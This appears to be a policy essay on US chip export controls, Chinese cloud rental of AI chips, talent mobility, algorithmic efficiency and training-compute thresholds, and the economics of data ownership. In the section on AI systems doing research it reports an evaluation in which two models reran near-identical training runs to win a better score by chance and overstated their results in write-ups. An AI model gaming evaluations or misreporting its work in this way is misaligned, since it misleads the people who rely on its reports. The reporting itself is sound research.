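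The leases can be very large. In December 2025 the Chinese technology company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which adds that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia on contracts of five to seven years. Nscale, a British company that rents out computing power, has about $3 billion of leases with Chinese customers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. One of these leases lets Tencent use 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia. Until November 2026 such leases were generally legal if the customer was not on a sanctions list and did not use the chips for a forbidden purpose.

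Nobody knows how much compute Chinese firms rent in total. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates between about 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. For the upper bound, she starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves about 16 million, and subtracting what the leading US AI developers use leaves 11 million. A further adjustment for smaller buyers leaves about 9 million available to rent. The lower bound comes from press reports of particular leases.

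The two ends of this range measure different things. Chinese firms could be renting 9 million only if they had taken all the world's spare cloud capacity, leaving none for anyone else. King thinks the true figure is probably near 670,000 if the press reports are accurate. That figure is close to Epoch AI's median for smuggling only by coincidence. She also cites a ChinaTalk simulation that gave about 1 million, enough to raise China's access to compute by at least 80%.

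Another way to look for rented compute is to estimate how much Chinese companies must be using, wherever the chips are. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* does this by calculating what it would take to train and serve the country's models. Its estimate is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, nearly the same as Zakaria's separate count of chips from every source. The two analysts compared numbers only after both had finished, but the demand-side estimate relies on a good deal of guesswork.

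Renting is likely to grow unless governments stop it. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected China's rented computing power to rise from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Rented chips would then make up almost a third of the 8.8 million H100-equivalents available to China. The forecast came out in October 2026, before the United States changed its rules.

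In one respect a government can control rental more easily than sale, because a cloud company keeps its chips and can end a customer's access at any time, whereas a smuggled chip is gone for good. Heim and Egan, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, point out that providers already measure how much compute each customer uses for billing. Billing records don't show who owns the customer, so Heim and Egan recommend that providers verify their customers' identities, much as banks do. According to King, providers that track their Chinese business don't publish the figures or, as far as she knows, share them with the US government.

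### The rules of 2026

In 2026 the United States eased exports of some chips to China, and later made it harder for Chinese companies to use chips outside China.

In January, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, dropped its presumption that it would refuse exports of the Nvidia H200 and similar chips to China and began reviewing each application (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The H200 is much better than the chips Chinese buyers could lawfully get before. It has more than six times the processing power of the H20, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

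To qualify for the new review, an exporter has to certify that:

- the sale will not delay orders from customers in the United States;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the number shipped to US customers;
- the buyer will check its own customers and keep unauthorised remote users out;
- an independent US laboratory will test samples from each shipment before it leaves.

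The exporter also has to list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. China Money Network reports that the US government takes 25% of the sales.

The 50% limit rises with American sales. If US customers had received 800,000 H200s, up to 400,000 could go to China. Since an H200 computes about as fast as an H100, that would be well over half of Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing power smuggled by the end of 2025. Oddly, under the rule BIS would consider an application to ship H200s to a Chinese company in Shenzhen on its merits, but it kept the presumption of refusal for the same company's offices in Singapore.

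Later in the year BIS turned to rental, and by August it was mapping how Chinese firms rented Nvidia chips overseas (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that in early November Chinese firms were rushing to reserve capacity before any new limits arrived. Downing reports that Nvidia meanwhile set its overseas cloud partners a quota of 51% for non-Chinese business.

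The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries. BIS will consider applications case by case, so how close the rule comes to the prohibition McGuire describes depends on how many licences the agency grants.

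"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a regulatory measure that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million units with about 50,000 H100s, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Tencent's 15,000 B200s would exceed it about twentyfold even if each were only as fast as an H100, and a B200 is considerably faster.

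An operator might try to stay under the limit by splitting a customer's chips across several sites. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS therefore adds together data centres that work as a single network. Unconnected sites still count separately, so a Chinese firm could in principle rent 700 chips at each of twenty unconnected sites. Those chips could answer users' requests but would be poorly suited to training one large model, because chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly.

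BIS has no general power over foreign cloud companies, so the rule controls the hardware they use. If a data centre begins to serve Chinese customers above the threshold after its chips have arrived, that change of use requires a licence. Operators that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". The threat is serious because cloud companies need a steady supply of new chips to stay competitive, and almost all the best chips depend on US technology.

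The rule also requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters are exempt in these five countries if the exporter files reports. The rental restrictions do not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. The rule also gives fabricators fewer ways to rebut the presumption that a chip is meant for data centres. McGuire expects this to stop Chinese shell companies from having AI chips made at TSMC and Samsung.

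The rule still seems to leave one gap, because it covers exports and a chip in a Texas data centre has never left the country, even if the customer using it is in Beijing.

### Pending bills and chip tracking

The Remote Access Security Act would address rental directly by extending export controls to cloud services, so BIS would not have to rely on its power over chip shipments. It passed the House of Representatives by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. The AI Overwatch Act would write the ban on selling Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking machines. McGuire expects Congress to pass both by the end of the year. None of the three bills had become law by early December 2026.

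The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025 and also still a bill, would require a way to verify the location of export-controlled chips. In the most discussed technique, a trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Singapore cannot be in mainland China.

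Location checks would have made the Megaspeed case simpler. Nvidia's staff had to look for the chips site by site and could not find about 50,000 of them. With location checks, the missing chips would have stopped responding or responded too slowly, possibly within days of being moved.

A missing response does not prove smuggling, though, because the chip may be broken, switched off or still in its box. The scheme also fails if smugglers can extract the secret key and use it to respond from another machine. It does not address rental, because a rented chip is where its owner says it is.

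### What the controls cost

Nvidia has lost sales in China, which imported almost $18 billion of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the licence requirement of April 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Huang has pressed Washington to allow more sales. But Nvidia's loss is smaller than the missing Chinese revenue, because when chips are scarce it can sell them to other buyers and lose only the difference in price. Beijing is also responsible for some of the lost sales, since it restricted H20 imports after Washington had allowed them again and is reportedly hesitant about the H200.

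Huang also warns that the controls encourage Chinese companies to develop competing chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) observes that controls have coincided with faster Chinese chip production, and that some Chinese developers have begun to train models on domestic chips. A company that cannot rely on Nvidia will accept a worse chip and help its maker improve it. Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, said in September 2026 that its next training chip would arrive in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule.

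The timing alone does not show that the controls caused this, because Beijing was already subsidising its chip industry before 2022. Production is still small. ServerNews cites an Epoch AI estimate that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have less than 4% of the computing power of those Nvidia ships worldwide. The main obstacle is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that sits beside the processor), which the United States also restricts.

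Individual data centres show a similar gap. Huawei's AI site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate from satellite images and public documents that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. They expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. So far, the controls have probably increased demand for Chinese chips more than supply. If Chinese firms solve the memory problem, supply could catch up within a few years, and the controls would have helped to create a competitor.

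The burden on lawful users is the least studied of these drawbacks. BIS estimated that its January rule would add 100 licence applications and 28.3 hours of paperwork a year, or 17 minutes per application. That can hardly include the time it takes to investigate customers or arrange laboratory tests.

The November rule affects many more companies. Data centres and chip exporters have to find out whether any large customer is Chinese-owned, directly or through other firms, and Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating their Chinese customers from the rest. A Malaysian cloud company now needs a licence for chips that a US competitor there can import without one. The exemption makes some sense because American investigators can more easily reach companies with US headquarters, but it also gives US firms a commercial advantage that has little to do with security.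 BIS issued the rule without first asking for comments (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), so affected companies can object only afterwards.

Closing off rental may also push some customers towards smugglers. A company that loses its lease in Johor still wants the computing power and will pay more for chips on the black market, which makes smuggling more profitable. Governments therefore need to tighten controls on rental and smuggling together.

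### Whether leakage defeats the purpose

Partial control of compute can be worthwhile, but how much leakage a government can accept depends on what the controls are for.

If the purpose is to keep China's total computing power well below that of the United States, the leaks have not prevented that. King expects China to own less than 5% as much compute as the United States in 2026. According to ServerNews, the Institute for Progress puts the US lead in training compute at about sixteenfold. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, written after a tour of several leading Chinese developers, concludes that a lack of compute is holding them back. It also mentions an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry.

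These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the controls, since US companies would probably have bought more chips than Chinese ones anyway. But Chinese buyers who pay up to double for smuggled chips would surely have bought many more at the normal price.

If the controls are meant to keep Chinese models far behind, they have done less well. The same Institute for Progress study found the best Chinese models only about six and a half months behind the best American ones, despite the sixteenfold difference in compute. Better methods and training on the outputs of American models can make up for some of the missing chips. A lead in compute may still matter more for running models than for building them, because a country with sixteen times the computing power can run far more copies of an equally good model.

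If the purpose is to prevent every dangerous training run, the present leakage is far too large. Even at Epoch AI's low estimate of 290,000 H100-equivalents, smuggled chips could supply several projects that each need tens of thousands. But smugglers do not deliver them all to one place. Dealers told the *New York Times* in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and the largest order any of them described was 2,000. Gathering enough for a frontier model from sellers like these would take dozens of purchases and a great deal of money, although the much larger shipments alleged in the Supermicro case suggest that some buyers no longer need to make so many purchases. Leasing is simpler. Tencent's contract gave it the use of 15,000 of the newest chips, with staff to maintain them.

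## Talent and training know-how

A developer with thousands of chips still needs people who can train a large model on them. These people choose the data, notice when a run is going wrong, and decide what to change while the chips sit idle. Most companies get this ability by hiring researchers who have trained large models elsewhere, and each one brings working time and knowledge.

An engineer's working time is rival, but the engineer's knowledge is not. If an engineer works out how to keep a very large training run stable and then moves to a competitor, the old employer loses the engineer's time but still has the method, and the new employer gains both. Another move would give the method to a third company.

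### What the law lets employers and governments forbid

Employers mostly rely on confidentiality agreements, backed by trade secret law, to stop departing staff from passing on what they know. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, provided the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A competitor that makes the same discovery independently does not violate the Act. Judges can order a former employee to return files or stop using a particular method, but the Act does not let them bar someone from a new job merely because of what that person knows.

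This limit matters in AI research because much of the useful knowledge is about what doesn't work. A researcher who remembers that a promising idea failed at large scale can save a new employer weeks of computing time by never suggesting it, and the old employer would have almost no way to prove that the researcher had used that knowledge.

A non-compete clause avoids the problem of proof by keeping the person away from competitors for a fixed period. When methods improve quickly, even a year's delay makes much of what someone remembers out of date. But California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, enforces almost none of these clauses. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most non-competes nationwide in 2024, but a Texas court struck down the ban, and the commission dropped its appeal in September 2025. English courts do enforce reasonable non-competes, and Business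 Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some staff in Britain from joining competitors for up to a year while still paying them.

The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's refusal to enforce noncompete agreements helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston, because engineers who changed jobs spread know-how among firms. Departures that hurt an employer can therefore benefit the industry, as growth theory would predict. But the same movement is a problem for a government that wants to limit who knows a dangerous method.

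Governments can use export law, visas and travel bans to limit the spread of know-how. US export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, although published research is exempt. Refusing a visa keeps a person out of the country, but they keep what they already know. A travel ban keeps a person in the country and may keep their knowledge there too, unless they publish it or explain it to a foreign colleague online.

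Travel bans also conflict with everyone's right to leave any country, which the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects with limited exceptions such as national security. China has signed the covenant but never ratified it. Trade secret law has a similar problem, because forbidding researchers to use anything they had learned at work would in practice keep them from working. Courts therefore try to protect particular secrets while leaving people free to use their general skills.

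### Pay, lawsuits and borders in 2025 and 2026

In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to hire researchers from its competitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. According to the *New York Times*, Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years and then accepted about $250 million.

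Such offers can make sense for a company with many chips, because the value of better methods grows with the number of chips that use them. If one person's ideas make 100,000 chips 5% more productive, the gain equals 5,000 extra chips, worth $150 million at $30,000 each.

High pay attracts people more effectively than it keeps them. *Wired* reported in August 2025 that two of Meta's recruits from OpenAI had returned to OpenAI within weeks. Employees keep what they learn during such a stay, and neither company can prevent that.

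Lawsuits are more effective against copied files than against hiring, because copying a file usually leaves a record that a court can examine, while a competitor may have many lawful reasons to hire the same people. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had taken confidential material about its Grok models before accepting a job at OpenAI. A judge temporarily barred him from generative AI work there. xAI then sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to get xAI's secrets. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the first version of that complaint because it did not adequately allege misconduct by OpenAI.

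Criminal cases take longer. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had uploaded more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI hardware and data-centre software to a personal account in 2022 and 2023. The verdict may deter others, but it came more than two years after the copying, and no court can be certain of finding every copy.

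Immigration policy affects where people work and can push them towards a competitor. In September 2025, the United States imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers who are abroad. The H-1B is the usual route for skilled foreign workers. The fee is small for a company that pays a researcher tens of millions, but a university or small company may be unable to afford it. In October 2025, China introduced a visa for young science and technology graduates that doesn't require a job offer.

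Chinese AI researchers already in the United States have mostly stayed so far. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did in 2025. But China no longer depends on bringing such people home, and American visa rules can't control researchers who have never left China. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution looked at about 200 researchers behind papers by the Chinese developer DeepSeek and found that more than half had never gone abroad to study or work.

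China has tried to keep its AI researchers at home. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, and *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees had been required to hand in their passports. These limits may well stop people from being recruited abroad. They do much less to keep know-how in China, since DeepSeek publishes detailed papers on its methods and lets anyone download its models.

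### How better methods weaken limits on compute

What a developer can achieve depends on its compute multiplied by how efficiently its methods use it. Researchers usually measure efficiency by how much less compute a newer method needs to match an older result. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition system, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. At that rate, efficiency doubles every 16 months.

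More recent work finds faster gains in language models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 test results to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then related capability to training compute:

C = k · ln F + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is the number of operations used to train it, k measures how much extra compute improves capability, and b measures the quality of the methods. Ho and colleagues estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since models in the same generation share methods and data. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

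Now suppose that export controls hold a developer to a tenth of the compute that the leader uses today. If the developer's methods become six times as efficient each year, it reaches the leader's present level in about 15 months, because 6^1.285 = 10 and 1.285 years is a little over 15 months. The answer depends heavily on the rate of improvement:

| Basis of the estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Time to make up for a tenfold shortage |
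|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 4.4 years |
| Llama 2 | 4-fold | 20 months |
| Average of three Llama generations | 6-fold | 15 months |
| Llama 3.1 | 20-fold | 9 months |

Ho and colleagues give an even wider full range, from no gain to a fiftyfold gain. They were suspicious of the high Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

The calculation also assumes that the developer obtains the same methods as the leader, whether by hiring people, reading papers or reinventing them, and that those methods work at its scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a model design saves 10% at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. Ho and colleagues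 assumed equal gains at every scale because they lacked the data to test this. That assumption is less of a problem for a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute than for one with a thousandth.

The leader will also improve during those 15 months. If both developers use the same methods and their compute grows at the same rate, the leader will still have ten times as much compute. In the formula, this gives it an advantage of k · ln 10, or about 0.39 units of capability. Leading models have gained about 0.55 units a year from better methods and more compute together, so the smaller developer would stay roughly eight months behind.

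For the sixteenfold American lead in training compute, the same arithmetic gives a lag of about ten months, while the Institute for Progress found a lag of six and a half months. The lag it found may be shorter because American companies divide their compute among more projects, or because Chinese developers can use distillation, training a model on another model's outputs. But k is so uncertain that the difference between the two figures may mean very little.

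Limits on compute can therefore preserve a relative lead, but they only delay any particular capability. A government that fears a specific capability, such as help with making a biological weapon, gains perhaps a year or two to prepare defences.

Even that may be optimistic, because the estimates rely on data from 2025 and earlier. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines how well OpenAI's models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code after their initial training. Since early 2026, this measure has improved about seven times faster than it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs could explain part of the change. Broader measures of capability have not sped up nearly as much, so the result is a reason to doubt the old rate, but it should not be used as an estimate of the new one.

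### Training thresholds and efficient models

Better methods also weaken laws that use training compute to identify powerful models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their threshold at 10^26 operations. Compute is useful here because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that set new records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, notes that the count includes training done after a model's initial training. Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have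 used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

Under SB 53, a company that trains even one model with more than 10^26 operations becomes a "frontier developer" and takes on some general duties. The duty to publish a report when a model comes out applies only to models above that threshold, which would have exempted many of the Claude models of 2026. The law does not cover a developer that never crosses the threshold. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the disclosure, reports that Kaplan thinks a company might in future stay at the frontier without any training run that large.

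Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOPs. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes its training is more efficient. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs pose systemic risk.

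EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the threshold could burden smaller developers and give better-funded ones an advantage. A training run of 10^25 FLOPs would take about 10,000 H100s for a month. Renting them at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $15 million, which many start-ups can afford. Much of the objection disappears if the law covers only developers above a minimum revenue, as SB 53 does for its heavier duties. But a revenue test would also exempt a small, well-funded group that trained a dangerous model and sold nothing.

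Legislators would also have to keep lowering the threshold. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need only 10^25 in about 15 months. McCandlish argues that rules should also take account of what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. Those are better guides to risk, but they are harder to measure, and a regulator can test for a capability only after a model has begun to acquire it.

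The same problem affects proposals for international agreements. The forum discussion concerns one such proposal, Plan A. Its designers reasoned that developers could safely publish their methods if inspectors monitored every computing cluster large enough to use them. Each time the methods become more efficient, inspectors have to find smaller clusters. Nesov replied that whether this has already defeated the plan depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require.

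A large stock of chips still matters. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its results. A company may run hundreds of experiments to find a better method, and anyone who learns of the method can skip them. Limits on compute therefore do more to slow the discovery of new methods than to stop others from using them.

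This is why developers guard such figures closely. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's text-prediction results in November 2026 even though they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). McCandlish likewise accepted that Anthropic's disclosure hurt the company competitively. A competitor that knows a result is possible with less compute has a good reason to look for the method, even if nobody discloses it.

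### When AI systems do the research

AI systems already do some of the work that companies pay researchers to do. The *Technical primer*, a November 2026 guide from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes AI agents that write code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments. In some projects they also propose ideas, though people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

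As AI systems become able to do more research, the scarce input shifts from researchers to chips. A company that wants twice as many human researchers has to outbid other employers or wait years for universities to train more. If an AI system can do the same work, the company can copy its weights in minutes, so the skill is no longer rival. But each running copy still occupies chips, which makes their supply matter more and visas and non-competes matter less.

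Employees can take their know-how to a competitor. If AI systems do the work instead, a company can keep the skill on its own servers more easily than it could keep its staff. But a thief who copies the weights gets the skill of the whole AI workforce at once, along with whatever know-how the model learned in training.

Current models' research skill depends on the task. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests the ability to design experiments and draw conclusions from them, using eight open-ended problems typical of AI research. The model decides which experiments to run, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, carries them out. Each attempt can use one H100 for up to 40 hours. At least two of 24 human experts tried each problem, and their best attempt at it became the standard for comparison.

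The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much experimental compute to reach the same score. An average attempt cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. Since December 2025, the efficiency of leading models on this test has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before.

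Good judgement about experiments can therefore partly substitute for chips, because it lets researchers learn much more from each hour of computing time. But growth in final scores on the same tasks has not accelerated, and the scores double only about every 14.6 months. One possible explanation is that extra compute adds little late in an attempt, so a slightly better score counts as a large saving in compute. The test also supplies the research problem, and its experiments are tiny compared with a frontier developer's.

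Models did much worse when they had to manage a whole project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training technique. The standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique people had recently invented in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that technique.

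GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its technique made training much slower, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15%. The technique also seems to borrow from older methods. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and their write-ups overstated the results. A company that used such systems would still need skilled people to check the work.

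Epoch AI also tested two newer models that had probably seen the paper in training and, in a separate experiment, gave Fable 5 the full text. None of these models matched the original result. This suggests that a method's published description leaves out some of the know-how that both people and AI systems need to make it work. However, the test covered only one technique, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier.

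The evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's research and concluded that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also concluded that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises these findings.

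Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions may well protect valuable know-how, but they also leave governments and the public relying on METR's judgement about how quickly AI is taking over the research.

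## Data ownership, sharing and hoarding

Data is nonrival, like training know-how, but it is usually easier to guard because a company can encrypt a large dataset and log who opens it. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) gives the example of self-driving cars, where the idea of machine learning is public but each firm gathers its own driving data and keeps it private.

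How well an owner can withhold data depends on what kind it is.

| Kind of data | Who can withhold it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Website owners, by blocking crawlers or requiring a log-in | Others already hold old copies |
| Licensed archives | Publishers, by contract and paywall | Pirate sites carry many of the same works |
| User records | The firm that runs the service | Breaches, and users' rights to take their data elsewhere |
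| Expert-made examples and ratings | The developer or its contractor | The same experts can make similar material for a competitor |
| Synthetic data (examples that AI models produce) | The developer that generated it | Anyone with a capable model can generate something similar |

*Data value and data governance* (Savona, 2026) classifies a person's data as a club good but a company's legally owned database as a private good. But the database is a club good too, because a second user doesn't reduce what the first can use.

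### What data does in the model

Jones and Tonetti wanted to know who should own the data that customers generate. In their model, every unit a firm sells produces one unit of data, as every mile in a Tesla produces driving records, and firms use data to improve their products. Two equations describe this:

Y_i = D_i^η · L_i

D_i = [αx + (1 − α)x̃N] · Y_i

Y_i is the output of firm i, L_i is its labour and D_i is the data it uses. The exponent η measures the importance of data. The firm uses a share x of its own customers' data, and other firms may use a share x̃ of it. N is the number of firms, and α is the weight of a firm's own data relative to everyone else's.

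N multiplies only x̃, so a firm benefits from the size of the economy only if others share with it. Suppose there are 100 firms and α is one half. If each firm uses all its own data and nobody shares, the bracket equals 0.5. If each also gets half of everyone else's data, the bracket equals 25.5, or 51 times as much.

Extra data has sharply diminishing returns. In the example, η is set to 0.06, so doubling a firm's data raises its output by only about 4%. But sharing multiplies data by far more than two, and higher output generates more data. Together, these effects multiply output by 51^(η/(1−η)), a gain of about 29%.

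### Why firms hoard, and what it costs

A firm that sells data earns money from it but also helps its competitors. The model represents the danger as a yearly chance of being displaced:

δ = (δ₀/2) · x̃²

When δ₀ is 0.4, a firm that sells all its data has a 20% chance of losing its market each year and lasts five years on average. A firm that sells 13% of its data has about a 0.3% chance of losing its market each year.

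Shareholders lose everything when a competitor displaces their firm. Jones and Tonetti explain in *Consumers should own their data* that society loses much less, because the knowledge of how to make the product survives and a new firm takes over. Firms therefore hold back data to avoid a loss that is mostly private. They also use all their customers' data, whatever those customers think about privacy.

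Consumers don't care which firm survives, so if they own the data, they weigh the payment against their privacy and sell to many firms. The table compares these outcomes with a ban on selling data and with the best possible allocation. Welfare is the fraction of consumption in the best allocation that would leave people as well off as they are in each case.

| | Own customers' data used | Data shared with other firms | Consumption per person | Yearly growth | Welfare |
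|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best allocation | 56% | 56% | 45.3 | 0.79% | 1 |
| Consumers own data | 49% | 49% | 44.7 | 0.79% | 0.995 |
| Firms own data | 100% | 13% | 40.7 | 0.79% | 0.925 |
| Selling data banned | 100% | 0% | 22.4 | 0.67% | 0.396 |

Consumers sell slightly too little data because firms with market power pay too little for it. Even so, welfare falls by only half a percent when consumers own the data, compared with 7.5% when firms own it and 60% under a ban.

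Jones and Tonetti also varied the two parameters they were least sure of, the threat of displacement and the cost of lost privacy. At their preferred value of η, consumer ownership was better than firm ownership by 5.5% on average. Firm ownership was better only when the threat of displacement was weak and concern for privacy was strong, and then by no more than about 0.2%.

### Assumptions behind the welfare numbers

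The loss of output from a ban depends on how many firms can learn from one another. The numerical example has about 100,000 firms, and each firm's data is equally useful to all the others. A ban therefore cuts the data available to each firm by a factor of roughly 56,000. Raising that number to the power η/(1 − η) gives about 2, so output halves. If a firm could learn from only ten others, the same calculation would give a loss of around 11%.

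The Center for Growth and Opportunity, an American research centre, argues that much data is too specific to one company to help another. It cites a study in which Gabriel Nicholas and Michael Weinberg asked engineers and executives how they would use exported Facebook data to build a competitor. Nicholas and Weinberg concluded that the data was not enough to recreate Facebook and was too specific to Facebook to be much use for anything else. When part of the casino company Caesars went bankrupt, assessors valued its customer loyalty programme at nearly $1 billion, but according to an official report, another company would probably struggle to absorb it.

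The Center for Growth and Opportunity goes too far when it adds that the model becomes undefined if data does not transfer. A firm can still learn from its own customers, as it does under the ban on sales. The objection is also weaker for language models than for loyalty programmes, because a chemistry textbook is about equally useful to every developer, while a list of one casino's regular guests is not equally useful to every casino.

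The estimated loss from a ban also depends heavily on η. Jones and Tonetti derived η from what they called a casual guess that data accounts for no more than 5% of gross domestic product (GDP). *The Missing Value of Data* (Bhutani, Ordoñez and Veldkamp, 2026) uses the quality of firms' revenue forecasts to estimate the value of data at about 1.5% of GDP. If the two percentages are comparable, which is uncertain, η would be about 0.02, and a ban would reduce output by about a fifth instead of half.

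Economy-wide averages are a poor guide for AI training. In image recognition, Jones and Tonetti found that doubling the number of training images cut the error rate by 5% to 6% on average, with no sign of levelling off at 300 million images in the main study they used. The monetary value of fewer errors varies by use.

The case for consumer ownership also depends on the model's assumption that consumers cannot promise exclusivity, perhaps because the law forbids such contracts. Under the Coase theorem, if people can bargain freely and at no cost, an asset ends up with whoever values it most, regardless of who owned it first. Without the assumption, a carmaker could therefore pay its customers never to sell their data to anyone else, which would bring back hoarding. A government that gave consumers ownership but allowed exclusive contracts might change very little, since most people would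 probably sign the data away in the terms of service.

The ranking of the three policies is more reliable than the size of the welfare differences between them. Jones and Tonetti reported welfare of 0.99 when consumers own data, 0.89 when firms own it and 0.34 under a ban on data sharing in slides from March 2020, which seem to use somewhat different settings.

### Rivalry in use and rivalry in profit

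In *A Model of the Data Economy*, Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026) assume that a firm loses a fraction of the data it sells with each sale. They make this assumption because, if sellers lost nothing, every competitive firm would sell all its data to every other firm, and firms don't do that. The fraction can represent lost market power, the effect of privacy rules, or the cost of making the trade.

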